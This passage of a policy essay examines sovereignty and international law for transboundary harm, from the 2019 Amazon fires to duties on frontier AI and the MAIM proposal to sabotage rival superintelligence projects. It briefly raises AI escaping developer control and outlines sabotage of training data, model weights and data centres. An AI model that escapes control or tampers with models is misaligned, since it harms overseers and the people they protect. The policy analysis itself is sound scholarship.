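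The colonial objection to outside action is that states have used universal rules to justify conquest before. Anghie's *The Evolution of International Law* begins with the sixteenth-century Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who accepted that the peoples of the Americas had reason and that natural law therefore bound them. He thought natural law gave the Spanish a right to travel and stay in the Americas if they did no harm. Keeping them out was, in his view, an act of war, so Spain could respond with force and take territory. The law formally applied to everyone equally, but only the Spanish were trying to enter another people's land.

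By the nineteenth century, European lawyers were denying sovereignty to peoples they considered uncivilised. In 1894 John Westlake, the professor of international law at Cambridge, wrote that "Government is the Test of Civilization". Local people passed if they could provide a government that let Europeans live the complex life they were used to and also protected the local population. If they could not, Europeans would govern. Siam was never formally a colony, but it had to sign treaties that left foreigners there under their own countries' laws. *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* notes that nobody ever codified the criteria and that in practice the model was Europe's own governments of the day.

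Westlake's argument is uncomfortably close to functionalism. He made sovereignty depend on performing certain functions, including the protection of foreigners, and let the strongest states judge whether a country performed them. But he tested whether a country was fit for Europeans to live and trade in, whereas the no-harm rule requires a country to keep serious damage from leaving its territory. A country that shut its borders completely would fail Westlake's test but could easily meet the no-harm rule. Formerly colonised countries also use the no-harm rule. Vanuatu, a small Pacific state, for example, led the campaign to take states' climate obligations to the International Court of Justice.

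The objection is strongest against demands for access. Vitoria treated refusing entry as an offence that could justify force, and a demand to admit foreign inspectors works the same way if refusal alone is enough to justify force. Supporters of conditional sovereignty could reduce this danger by requiring inspecting states to open their own sites on the same terms.

### The Amazon dispute of 2019

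About 60 per cent of the Amazon rainforest is in Brazil. The forest stores carbon and helps regulate the climate and water supplies, so clearing it affects people elsewhere. Jair Bolsonaro became Brazil's president in January 2019 and encouraged development in the forest.

The dispute over armed intervention began before the worst fires. On 5 August, the American international relations scholar Walt (2019), in *Who Will Save the Amazon (and How)?*, imagined a future US president giving Brazil one week to stop destructive deforestation or face a naval blockade and air strikes on critical infrastructure. In this scenario, China would veto any Security Council resolution, but a coalition of concerned states would support the operation. Brazil could receive compensation if it stopped the deforestation before the operation began.

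Walt called the scenario far-fetched and said he was not recommending force, then or later. He wanted to know how far states would go to prevent irreversible damage. He also pointed out what he called a cruel paradox. The five largest emitters of greenhouse gases were China, the United States, India, Russia and Japan. Four of them have nuclear weapons, and threatening any of the five would be pointless. Brazil was a plausible target because it controlled something the whole world needed and was not a great power. Blame had little to do with it, which makes the scenario a strong example for critics of conditional sovereignty.

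According to Opinio Juris' *New Rule* (2019), the magazine first ran Walt's article under a headline he had not chosen, about who would invade Brazil. Brazil's embassy in Washington called the piece irresponsible. The headline drew attention in Brazil for days, and Bolsonaro's supporters used it against his critics, according to AS/COA, which covers the Americas. Brian Winter, AS/COA's vice president for policy, said that fear of a foreign invasion of the Amazon had always been central to Brazil's identity.

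On 10 August 2019, farmers around Novo Progresso, in the state of Pará, set fires together to show that they meant to keep advancing into protected land. Søndergaard and Campos (2020), in *Contemporary Sovereignty Framings*, report that fires there rose by about 300 per cent compared with the days before, and that some of the arsonists said they wanted to show the new president, Jair Bolsonaro, that they were ready to work. Recorded fires in Brazil were up 82 per cent on 2018, and deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon rose by about half, from 7,229 to 10,896 square kilometres. Bolsonaro blamed environmental groups but gave no evidence. Søndergaard and Campos blame the government's permissive signals. The farmers' statements support that explanation for Novo Progresso, though national totals also depend on the weather and on beef and soy prices.

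Other governments then used pressure short of force. Norway and Germany, which had supplied nearly all the money in a forest protection fund, suspended payments. The G7 and G20 Research Groups record that on 23 August France withdrew its support for a trade agreement between the European Union and Mercosur, the South American bloc that includes Brazil. At a meeting in France at the end of August, the G7 group of rich countries offered Brazil just over $22 million to fight the fires. Brazil rejected the offer but accepted about $12 million from Britain.

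The French president, Emmanuel Macron, went furthest. The Lokmat Times reported that he told French television he respected Brazil's sovereignty, but added "We cannot allow you to destroy everything". He also said that giving the Amazon an international status was a possible way forward. *Should the international community protect the Amazon?* (Vennin, 2019) explains that international action could follow under this idea if a state took obvious and concrete measures "clearly against the interest of the planet". Macron conceded that this would need much political and legal work. The condition does not specify who decides what the planet's interest is, or what the action would be. Activists also asked why it would apply to Brazil and not to the United States, the second-largest emitter, which had announced it was leaving the Paris climate agreement.

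Haass made the fuller argument in Project Syndicate, and his idea of sovereign obligation fits the case closely. He wrote that deforestation would be Brazil's business alone if it caused only local damage, but that other countries have a legitimate concern once the effects cross borders. He argued that Brazil should be seen as the Amazon's "custodian, not its owner". He preferred incentives, but since Brazil was not responding to them, he proposed considering tourism boycotts, sanctions and tariffs. He cited as a precedent the 2001 ultimatum to Afghanistan's Taliban government to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders.

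The precedent is a poor fit because al-Qaeda had deliberately killed nearly 3,000 people in one day, while Brazil was adding to a problem that every industrial country had helped to cause. The argument also doesn't need to treat Brazil as a custodian. A custodian looks after something for its owner, and it is unclear who could speak for humanity as the owner of a forest in Brazil. A country that owns its forest outright can still have a duty, as a factory owner does, not to use its property in ways that seriously damage others, and that duty alone could justify Haass's tariffs.

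Bolsonaro replied that discussing the Amazon at the G7 without the countries of the region showed a colonialist mindset. In September he told the UN General Assembly that it was a fallacy to call the forest the heritage of humankind and a misconception to call it the lungs of the world (UN News, 2019). He was right about the lungs, because a mature forest uses roughly as much oxygen as it produces, but that did not answer the complaint about carbon. The United Nations' *GA / BRAZIL BOLSONARO* also quotes him as saying that any help must come "in full respect of Brazilian sovereignty". He was therefore not refusing all cooperation, and the British money shows that Brazil would accept some on its own terms.

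Brazil had good grounds to object to the talk of international status and blockades, but its complaint about the trade measures was weak. National control, applied evenly, also protects countries that refuse to trade. If Brazil is free to decide how to use its land, France is equally free to decide which trade agreements to ratify, and nobody had a duty to keep paying into a forest fund. Criticism at a summit is not intervention either, as Canada and Germany interpret the rule.

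It is also unclear whose self-determination Brazil was defending. Bolsonaro had repeatedly challenged the demarcation of indigenous lands in the forest. Patten notes that the UN's 2007 declaration on indigenous peoples gives them a right to self-determination, including self-government in their local affairs. A government that overrides this right at home weakens its own appeal to self-determination abroad.

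Several people looked for alternatives to coercion. Walt suggested paying countries to preserve forests, but saw that this might encourage others to threaten destruction in the hope of being paid. Ecuador had asked for money in 2007 to leave the oil under Yasuní National Park in the ground. The effort failed, and oil companies got permission to drill in 2013. Lucien Chabason, an adviser at the French think tank IDDRI, thought Western pressure might backfire and favoured regional agreements such as the 1999 pact that helped clean up the Rhine. The Amazon countries have had a treaty since 1978, but Vennin describes it as widely ignored.

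Søndergaard and Campos argue for a mild form of conditional sovereignty. They would make sovereignty depend on a country's serious efforts to deal with climate change, but they do not want powerful states to impose this condition from above, partly because they expect a nationalist backlash. They take Brazil's history seriously, but they leave open what happens when a government makes no effort and its voters approve.

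### National control of artificial intelligence

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. He appealed to the independence and sovereignty of nations. He repeated the rejection at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

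This position is about institutions, and it leaves room for cooperation between governments. It also coexists with American export controls, which have restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022. The two are consistent if sovereignty includes a country's right to choose its customers, as it did for France in 2019. But a government that uses trade to slow AI development elsewhere can't easily object in principle when others use trade to influence its own.

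China also appeals to sovereignty, but it supports discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says countries should respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI products, and it opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It also says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, a principle that suits China because it faces chip controls. The initiative accepts that AI built in one country can threaten the independence of another, which makes it hard to argue that AI development is purely a domestic matter.

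Poorer countries mostly ask for access to AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. A year later the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa and Ethiopia, called for AI governance that provides access and capacity-building in accordance with each country's laws. Few of these countries could afford giant training runs, so they worry less about a foreign veto over them than about rules that would leave them permanently dependent on a few foreign suppliers. Open-weight models matter a great deal to them because a university in Addis Ababa, for example, can run and adapt one without an American company's permission.

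Anyone who wants to restrict training or open-weight release therefore faces the same complaint that Mahathir made about forests. The best reply is to distinguish using AI from building the most dangerous models. A clinic needs a reliable medical model, but not the weights of a model that can design pathogens. Most states gave up nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. A similar bargain on AI would be fairer than a bare prohibition. Its weakness is that a supplier can cut off a service it hosts for political or commercial reasons, whereas users keep the weights they have downloaded.

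Sovereignty also gives states a reason to fear other states' AI. A country far ahead in AI could override its rivals' sovereignty without sending soldiers. It might break into their networks at will, make their weapons useless, or flood their politics with persuasion they cannot match. Walzer's Swedish chemical resembles this kind of persuasion, and he thought using it would be wrong even though it would cause no pain and produce a better government.

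Supporters of national control take this fear as a reason for every country to build its own AI and to resist any international body that the leading state might capture. But few countries have the chips, electricity and engineers to build AI at the largest scale, so the right to build would give most countries no real protection. Supporters of conditional sovereignty conclude instead that the leading state must accept limits, because unlimited freedom for one country could end self-government in the others. That follows from the value that Walzer and Roth defend, but the leading state is also the one that others would find hardest to compel.

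## The legal duty to prevent harm abroad

International lawyers mostly take a position between conditional sovereignty and national control. A state keeps its sovereign right to govern its territory however badly it behaves, but it owes duties to other states, including those under the no-harm rule. If it breaches a duty, it must stop the breach and repair the damage. On this view, states neighbouring a dangerous laboratory have a legal claim against the host government, but no general right to enter the laboratory or shut it down themselves.

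### Absolute claims over rivers

Lawyers worked out this position partly in disputes over rivers. In the 1890s Mexico complained that American farmers were taking so much water from the upper Rio Grande that little reached Ciudad Juárez. The US Attorney General, Judson Harmon, advised in 1895 that the United States owed Mexico nothing, because it had absolute sovereignty over water on its own soil. On that view, an upstream state may take all of a river's water before it reaches its neighbour. Downstream states have sometimes claimed the opposite, that they are entitled to receive a river in its natural volume and quality. This claim, called absolute territorial integrity, would let them forbid almost any dam upstream.

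Few states can hold either claim consistently without hurting their own interests. The United States is upstream of Mexico on the Rio Grande but downstream of Canada on the Columbia. In 1906 it signed a treaty promising Mexico a fixed amount of Rio Grande water every year, while denying that the law required this.

The Lake Lanoux case, decided in 1957, concerned a French plan to generate electricity with water from a lake in the Pyrenees and return the same quantity to the river before it reached Spain. Spain argued that the plan required its agreement. The tribunal held that France had to consult Spain in good faith and take its interests into account, but that Spain had no veto. It noted that Spain had not alleged any pollution. Such a claim might have changed the result.

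### Trail Smelter

The best-known case on cross-border pollution concerned a Canadian company's lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the border. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Under a treaty signed in 1935, Canada paid $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the two governments referred later damage to a tribunal made up of an American, a Canadian and a Belgian. UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952), from the United Nations' series of arbitral awards, contains the treaty and the tribunal's two decisions.

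In 1938 the tribunal awarded another $78,000 for damage to farmland and timber up to October 1937. It rejected most of the other American claims. The United States had not proved that the fumes injured livestock, and the tribunal considered the losses of local shops, whose customers had become poorer, "too indirect, remote, and uncertain" to compensate. It also awarded nothing for violated sovereignty. The only loss the United States had listed under that heading was the cost of its own investigation, which the treaty did not cover.

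The case is famous for the principle in its final decision, in 1941, that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, so that fumes injure another state's territory or people. The principle applies if the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. The tribunal knew of no earlier international ruling on air pollution, so it drew on US Supreme Court cases between American states. In one, Missouri tried to stop Illinois from polluting the Mississippi with sewage, and the Court refused, partly because Missouri's own towns did the same. A country with advanced AI projects could raise a similar defence if a rival with equally risky projects complained about them. Countries without such projects would be less open to that defence, but they usually have the least influence.

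The tribunal let the smelter keep operating, but after two scientists had studied the valley's air for three growing seasons, it set hourly emission limits that varied with the wind and the season. If a recorder six miles downstream showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive 20-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its sulphur emissions by four tons an hour. In badly stagnant air it had to stop emitting altogether. Both governments received monthly reports and could seek changes as the science improved. The United States had asked for automatic payments whenever readings passed a set level, but the tribunal thought this would hamper the plant unnecessarily.

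This threshold was complete, but it depended on a physical quantity that instruments could record every few minutes, and on three years of study while the smelter kept running. It also depended on Canada, which had agreed to the arbitration and did not dispute the general principle, so the case offers little guidance on a host state that refuses to appear.

### Corfu Channel and the word "knowingly"

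On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Albanian part of the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016), from New York University's IILJ, gives the toll as 45 dead and 42 wounded. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. Britain alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance, but the International Court of Justice held that Britain's evidence was not certain enough for so grave a charge.

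The Court still held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5. It relied on every state's duty not to "knowingly" allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Albania's control of the waters did not by itself show that it knew, but the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because a state's exclusive control can prevent a victim from getting direct proof.

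According to the ICJ's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), Albania was watching the strait closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. When the Court's experts sailed a blacked-out boat past one of the lookout posts on a moonless night, observers there could see and hear it. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, its coastguards had almost two hours between sighting the British ships and the first explosion, and sent no warning.

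Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the strait for mines against Albania's wishes. The Court's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), records a unanimous finding against Britain over the sweep. Although Albania had failed in its duty and dozens of people had died as a result, its sovereignty still protected it from a foreign navy gathering evidence in its waters. The ruling is the clearest judicial support for the middle position and a serious difficulty for the view that existing law already makes sovereignty conditional. In practice, Britain bore the loss for decades, because Albania did not settle the compensation until the 1990s.

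The word "knowingly" makes the duty hard to apply to AI. Albania had lookouts watching the strait, but most governments have nothing comparable inside AI companies. Even the company may not know what its systems are doing. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If only actual knowledge counts, a government can avoid responsibility by not monitoring. Many lawyers therefore read the duty as covering what a state should have known, though the judgment does not say this explicitly.

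### The articles of 2001

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) require states to assess the risk of harm before it occurs. The threshold is "significant" harm, which the Commission's commentary defines as more than detectable but less than "serious" or "substantial". This is lower than the threshold in the *Trail Smelter* case. The harm must still have a real effect on things such as health, property, industry or the environment, and it must be objectively measurable.

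The articles define risk by combining probability with the size of the harm, so they cover "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as well as a high probability of significant harm. They would therefore cover an AI project with a small chance of killing many people abroad, if it met the other conditions.

The host state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. The standard is due diligence, the reasonable effort expected of a good government, and it rises with the danger. More specific duties follow from it:

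1. The host must require operators to get permission before they start a covered activity or make a major change to it.
2. It must base that decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad.
3. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, it must notify the states likely to be affected and send them the available information. It should then wait up to six months for their reply before it decides.
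4. It must consult them, if they ask, about measures to prevent the harm. If they cannot agree, it may go ahead, but it has to take their interests into account.

A state that has received no notice can ask for consultations itself. During consultations, it can ask the host to take precautions and, where appropriate, pause the activity for a reasonable period. The host may withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, but it must in good faith share as much as it can. If a dispute continues, either side can require an impartial fact-finding commission.

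These rules differ in legal force. Pemmaraju, who led the work as the Commission's special rapporteur, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the General Assembly took note of the articles. States have not turned them into a treaty. The general duty of prevention still binds states as customary law, and courts treat the duty to assess major risks in much the same way, but few lawyers would say the six-month wait is customary law.

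The procedural duties matter because a state can break them before any damage occurs. In a 2010 judgment on pulp mills along the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice declared that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties by authorising the mills without first giving the notice a river treaty required. Argentina failed to prove harmful pollution, and the Court let the remaining mill run. By contrast, under the Commission's rules on state responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. Some lawyers object that carelessness alone should breach a duty of care. If the Commission is right, a state complaining about an untested AI model before any accident would have its strongest case on the missing assessment or notice.

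### What "physical consequences" leaves out

The 2001 articles apply only to harm that an activity causes "through its physical consequences". The Commission added this phrase to exclude the foreign effects of monetary and economic policy, such as those of the American interest rates discussed in the previous section.

The requirement of physical consequences excludes many of the harms AI can cause. Foreign workers who lose their jobs to an AI system and voters misled by AI-written propaganda have no claim under the articles. Stolen data and drained bank accounts are also hard to bring under them. A computer attack that shuts down a hospital's ventilators kills people physically, but it reaches them as signals through a network, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the articles cover it.

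A further obstacle is the commentary's requirement that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the harm flow from that quality. The risk that a stockpile of weapons explodes by accident is covered, for example, but the chance that someone will use the weapons in a war is not. If a terrorist in another country uses an open-weight model to design a pathogen, the deaths are physical, but they result from the terrorist's choice and not from any physical quality of the published weights, much as with weapons used in a war. A model that escapes its developer's control and damages a power station by itself is closer to the accidental explosion, though its weights still have no hazardous physical property like explosiveness.

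One response is to read the phrase broadly, which fits its purpose better than its wording, since the Commission drafted it to exclude economic policy and was not thinking about software. The Corfu Channel duty also avoids the problem because it protects the rights of states and does not require physical harm. But it does require knowledge, and the victim's government has to identify a right that the private act violated.

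### The climate opinion of 2025

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave the advisory opinion on climate change that Vanuatu had campaigned for. The judges held unanimously that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that the standard of due diligence is stringent because the danger is so great. The Court also held that this duty applies alongside the climate treaties, rejecting the argument of several large emitters that the treaties contained all their obligations.

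Two parts of the opinion would help the case for a duty on AI. A state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies, even if it did not emit the gases itself. It can also be responsible for its own share of harm to which many states contribute, which answers a host state's argument that other countries are building the same technology. To claim compensation, an injured state would still have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its loss.

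The opinion is not binding, and it concerns the environment. The Court also had decades of assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments had approved line by line. Forecasts of AI disasters have no comparable scientific agreement, so one cannot assume that the opinion's "stringent" standard applies to AI. The opinion does show that judges will apply an old duty to a global danger that nobody had in mind when the smelter case began.

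### Due diligence in cyberspace

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow the use of their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. Governments disagree about whether international law also makes this a binding duty.

Finland, France and the Netherlands have called due diligence an obligation, as Coco and Dias (2024) report in *'Handle with Care'*. Germany, Japan and Estonia take a similar position, and the African Union and the European Union endorsed the duty in common statements in 2024. The United States, however, said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and sense of legal obligation needed for a general rule. Britain reasoned the same year that states would not have called the norm voluntary if they already thought it was law. Israel has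 denied that such a rule exists, and New Zealand was not convinced in 2020 that one had formed.

Supporters of a general duty to prevent harm abroad think it covers every technology unless states make an exception, so nobody has to prove a special rule for computers. Sceptics want evidence that states accept that it applies to computers. They also worry that a country that hosts many servers could face complaints about attacks that merely pass through them, and that a strict duty could push governments to monitor private networks. The Oxford Process (2022), a series of meetings and statements by international lawyers, offers a limited version for health care, under which a state that knows or should know of an attack from its territory must take feasible measures to stop it.

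The supporters have the better argument that the duty covers new technology by default. The Corfu judgment described the duty as a general principle, and nobody thinks it needed separate confirmation for drones. But the states that disagree include the United States, which hosts several of the leading AI companies, and Britain, which hosts important AI laboratories. Even if the duty binds the main host, the United States, over its objection, other states will find it hard to enforce.

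### Arguments that the duty reaches AI

Coco and Dias make the most systematic case from existing law. They describe due diligence as a flexible standard that appears in many separate obligations, so nobody has to settle whether it is also a rule of its own. They think both the Corfu Channel duty and the no-harm rule apply to AI because neither depends on the technology involved. They read the Corfu duty as covering acts that a state should know about, whether by private parties or governments. For example, they think recommendation algorithms that spread falsehoods about elections and medical treatments can violate a victim state's right to non-intervention.

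Those examples show the risk of extending the duty too far. Intervention requires coercion, and a social media company probably does not coerce anybody by recommending a false post. Coco and Dias have a stronger case with a computer attack on a hospital, because the host government's duty there depends much less on a disputed idea of what counts as harm.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, argues instead from human rights. It starts from the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty does not justify putting off protection against serious and irreversible harm. It treats this as a general principle of international law and combines it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from private parties as well as from officials. It concludes that states are already obliged to regulate AI to reduce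 the risk of human extinction, even though experts do not agree on its probability. The German law professor Silja Vöneky makes a similar argument in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, saying that human rights require states to reduce massive risks even if the probability is low or unclear.

This route avoids the problem of physical consequences, since a death counts however it is caused. But governments and courts have not agreed that precaution is a binding general principle, and the United States has long resisted treating it as one. Human rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's own territory or jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states must consider foreseeable threats to life abroad from activities at home, but its comments do not bind governments. China has signed the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political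 Rights, but has not ratified it. A threat to all of humanity partly avoids the limit on whom the treaties protect, because it also endangers the host state's own population, which the state clearly has a duty to protect.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, is more cautious. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, it says international law "arguably" requires states to take care over AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. The duty would cover malfunction as well as misuse. But states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and agents can behave unpredictably. A host state could argue that nobody foresaw a particular action. That defence should fail if the kind of harm was foreseeable.

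When a country's leading AI companies say publicly that their products could be catastrophic, its government can dispute the probability, but it also cannot easily claim under existing law that it was unaware of the danger. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, treat such warnings as a reason for urgent international legal work.

### What a diligent host would do

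If a government accepts the duty and has a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) on its soil, it would first need a law requiring the company to report very large training runs and get permission for the most dangerous steps. It would also need officials who understand what the company reports. The judgment on the pulp mills requires states to enforce such rules vigilantly as well as adopt them. The Commission expects more from states with advanced economies, so the United States could not plead a shortage of experts as a poor country might.

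Coco and Dias list impact assessments, testing, continued oversight and human involvement among the measures a state may have to take. For a frontier AI developer, the assessment would have to cover risks to people abroad, for instance by testing whether the model can break into foreign power grids or help someone make a pathogen. Government specialists should be able to repeat the tests. The state would also need reports of serious incidents within hours or days, protection of the model's weights against theft, and legal power to stop a training run or a release. A government that had this power and ignored a clear warning would be in much the same position as Albania in the Corfu Channel case.

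Notification would have to work differently for AI than for rivers. A widely used model is likely to affect nearly every state, and it could be out of date before a six-month wait ended. A host could publish a summary of its assessment and give details of the most dangerous abilities only to a few governments or an international body, since those details could help attackers. The duty is simpler in emergencies, when the 2001 articles require a host to warn affected states without delay. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, describes a channel for AI accidents that the two countries agreed to set up on 24 September 2026. A hotline helps a host meet its duty to warn only if its government knows about the emergency.

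The duty to prevent harm abroad would not oblige a state to ban frontier AI, because due diligence allows some risk. The Trail tribunal quoted a Swiss court that let a shooting range near a cantonal border reopen after improvements, because demanding the removal of all danger went "too far". The Swiss court also refused to require more precautions near the border than in the interior. Applied to AI, that reasoning would give foreigners little protection against a government willing to put its own people at serious risk. The 2001 articles protect foreigners better because their standard of care does not depend on what the host state accepts at home.

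Under a duty of care, a host state that took every proper precaution would owe nothing to the victims if a disaster happened anyway. Porcaro wants American courts to treat advanced AI like dynamite blasting, so that those who run it pay for the damage however careful they were. A 1972 treaty sets a similar rule for space objects that fall to Earth, making the launching state pay for the damage, but no treaty does the same for AI.

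## Proposals to stop dangerous AI projects in other countries

Under a duty of care, the state where developers work still decides whether they can build a dangerous AI system. Some researchers think this doesn't protect everyone else enough if a single project could kill most of humanity or let one country dominate the rest. Since 2025 they have published detailed plans for other states to stop such a project, by sabotage or air strikes if necessary. The plans concern superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task.

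### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power will do nothing while a rival builds superintelligence, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states therefore have a strong reason to disable the project early, and a government that expects this has a reason not to start. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

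They expect states to escalate roughly in this order:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or the weights, so that the finished model disappoints its makers.
3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers visibly disable a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
4. **Physical attack.** Armed forces strike the data centre, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think this will probably be unnecessary.
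5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument is at its core a prediction. They call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the default, and they do not argue that the target has broken a rule or lost any rights. Someone can likewise predict that a country will invade its neighbour over a canal without thinking that the neighbour has lost its right to the canal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default if sabotage turns out to be easy.

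Their paper also advises governments to tell each other which steps they would take and when, prepare cyberattacks, build data centres far from cities, and develop inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre running consumer chatbots. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. In a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that this description better fits the bid for dominance, and that sabotage can be a proportionate form of self-defence.

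This reply works only if building superintelligence already counts as something like an attack. A government may want dominance, but a company may train a very capable model to sell it, and other countries could have trouble telling the two projects apart for a long time.

### What rivals can see

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks deterrence depends on information that states will not have. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he points out that spies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can notice a better algorithm. Senior officials in Washington said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent far less than American developers. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and at least a dozen American laboratories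 work on frontier models, some of them across several sites. An agent who monitors a rival laboratory's progress can also steal its methods, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft.

Arnold describes two mistakes that American analysts might make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and sabotage the project needlessly. Or they might not notice a new model architecture until it was too late to respond. Because the second mistake could be fatal, an anxious government will tend to risk the first. Each side also knows that the other is reasoning this way, which gives both a motive to strike early, hide their progress and spread false reports that they are behind.

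Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but say the race to superintelligence creates them, with or without a doctrine of deterrence. They argue that without agreed steps and inspections, frightened states would attack anyway, and with less warning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise notes that the risk of escalation rises under deterrence but also in an unrestrained race.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor visibility would be dangerous under any policy. But a declared policy of sabotage gives governments another motive for secrecy, because telling rivals where the largest training cluster is also gives them a target. They expect states to accept inspection because the alternative is worse. That is plausible when two governments both fear losing the race, but less so when one thinks it is winning.

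### Where the line is

Critics also complain that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name one trigger, an "intelligence recursion", the point at which AI systems carry out AI research and development fully autonomously rather than helping human researchers. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier trigger if necessary.

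They add that deterrence can work without an exact threshold for retaliation. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Laws also restrain people even when they rely on imprecise words like "reasonable".

The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because everybody notices when a grid fails and the argument is about who did it. Inside a company, AI moves gradually from helping researchers to replacing them, and even the managers might disagree about when that happened. A vague line deters well when both sides will recognise a clear violation, but here a government could cross it while sincerely believing that it had not. Time is also a problem, since the safety of the sequence of steps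 comes from starting small and waiting for an answer, and a three-month recursion would leave little time for that.

### Whether threats would calm or provoke

RAND's researchers have been the most persistent critics of MAIM. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and his *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) repeats and extends the case he made with Rehman and Karl Mueller in 2025. He thinks the threat of attack is not credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argues that a state could prevent the attack by reaching superintelligence quickly enough, which gives states a reason to hurry. In his view, the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the official plan.

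Rehman and his co-authors also questioned whether the threat of sabotage deters at all. They argued that a government loses its project whether it stops or carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without preventing superintelligence, because it slows a rival's project, makes the rival spend money on protection, and steers it away from the riskiest methods. A rival that ignores every warning also reveals its intentions. They think the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading because MAIM relies on disrupting projects in advance rather than on retaliation, so it works even if nobody can prove who did the damage.

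The two sides seem to have different operations in mind. Destroying a great power's whole AI industry would take something like the war that Mazarr describes. Sabotaging one training run might take a few skilled hackers, since security at many laboratories is poor. But the developer can restart the run, so the attacker would have to strike repeatedly against defences that improve each time. The result would be a long covert campaign between nuclear powers, which would be less settled than the word "deterrence" suggests.

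The prediction also depends on what leaders believe. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists as its first premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. Delaney writes that this depends on the gap between the two countries, not on when one of them reaches a given threshold. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Delaney, doubts that either country will get far enough ahead. Mazarr finds that neither government currently behaves as if a decisive moment were near. According to *Against racing to AGI*, deterrence fails if even one important decision-maker has not heard of it, and it will probably be temporary because better hardware and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier to run.

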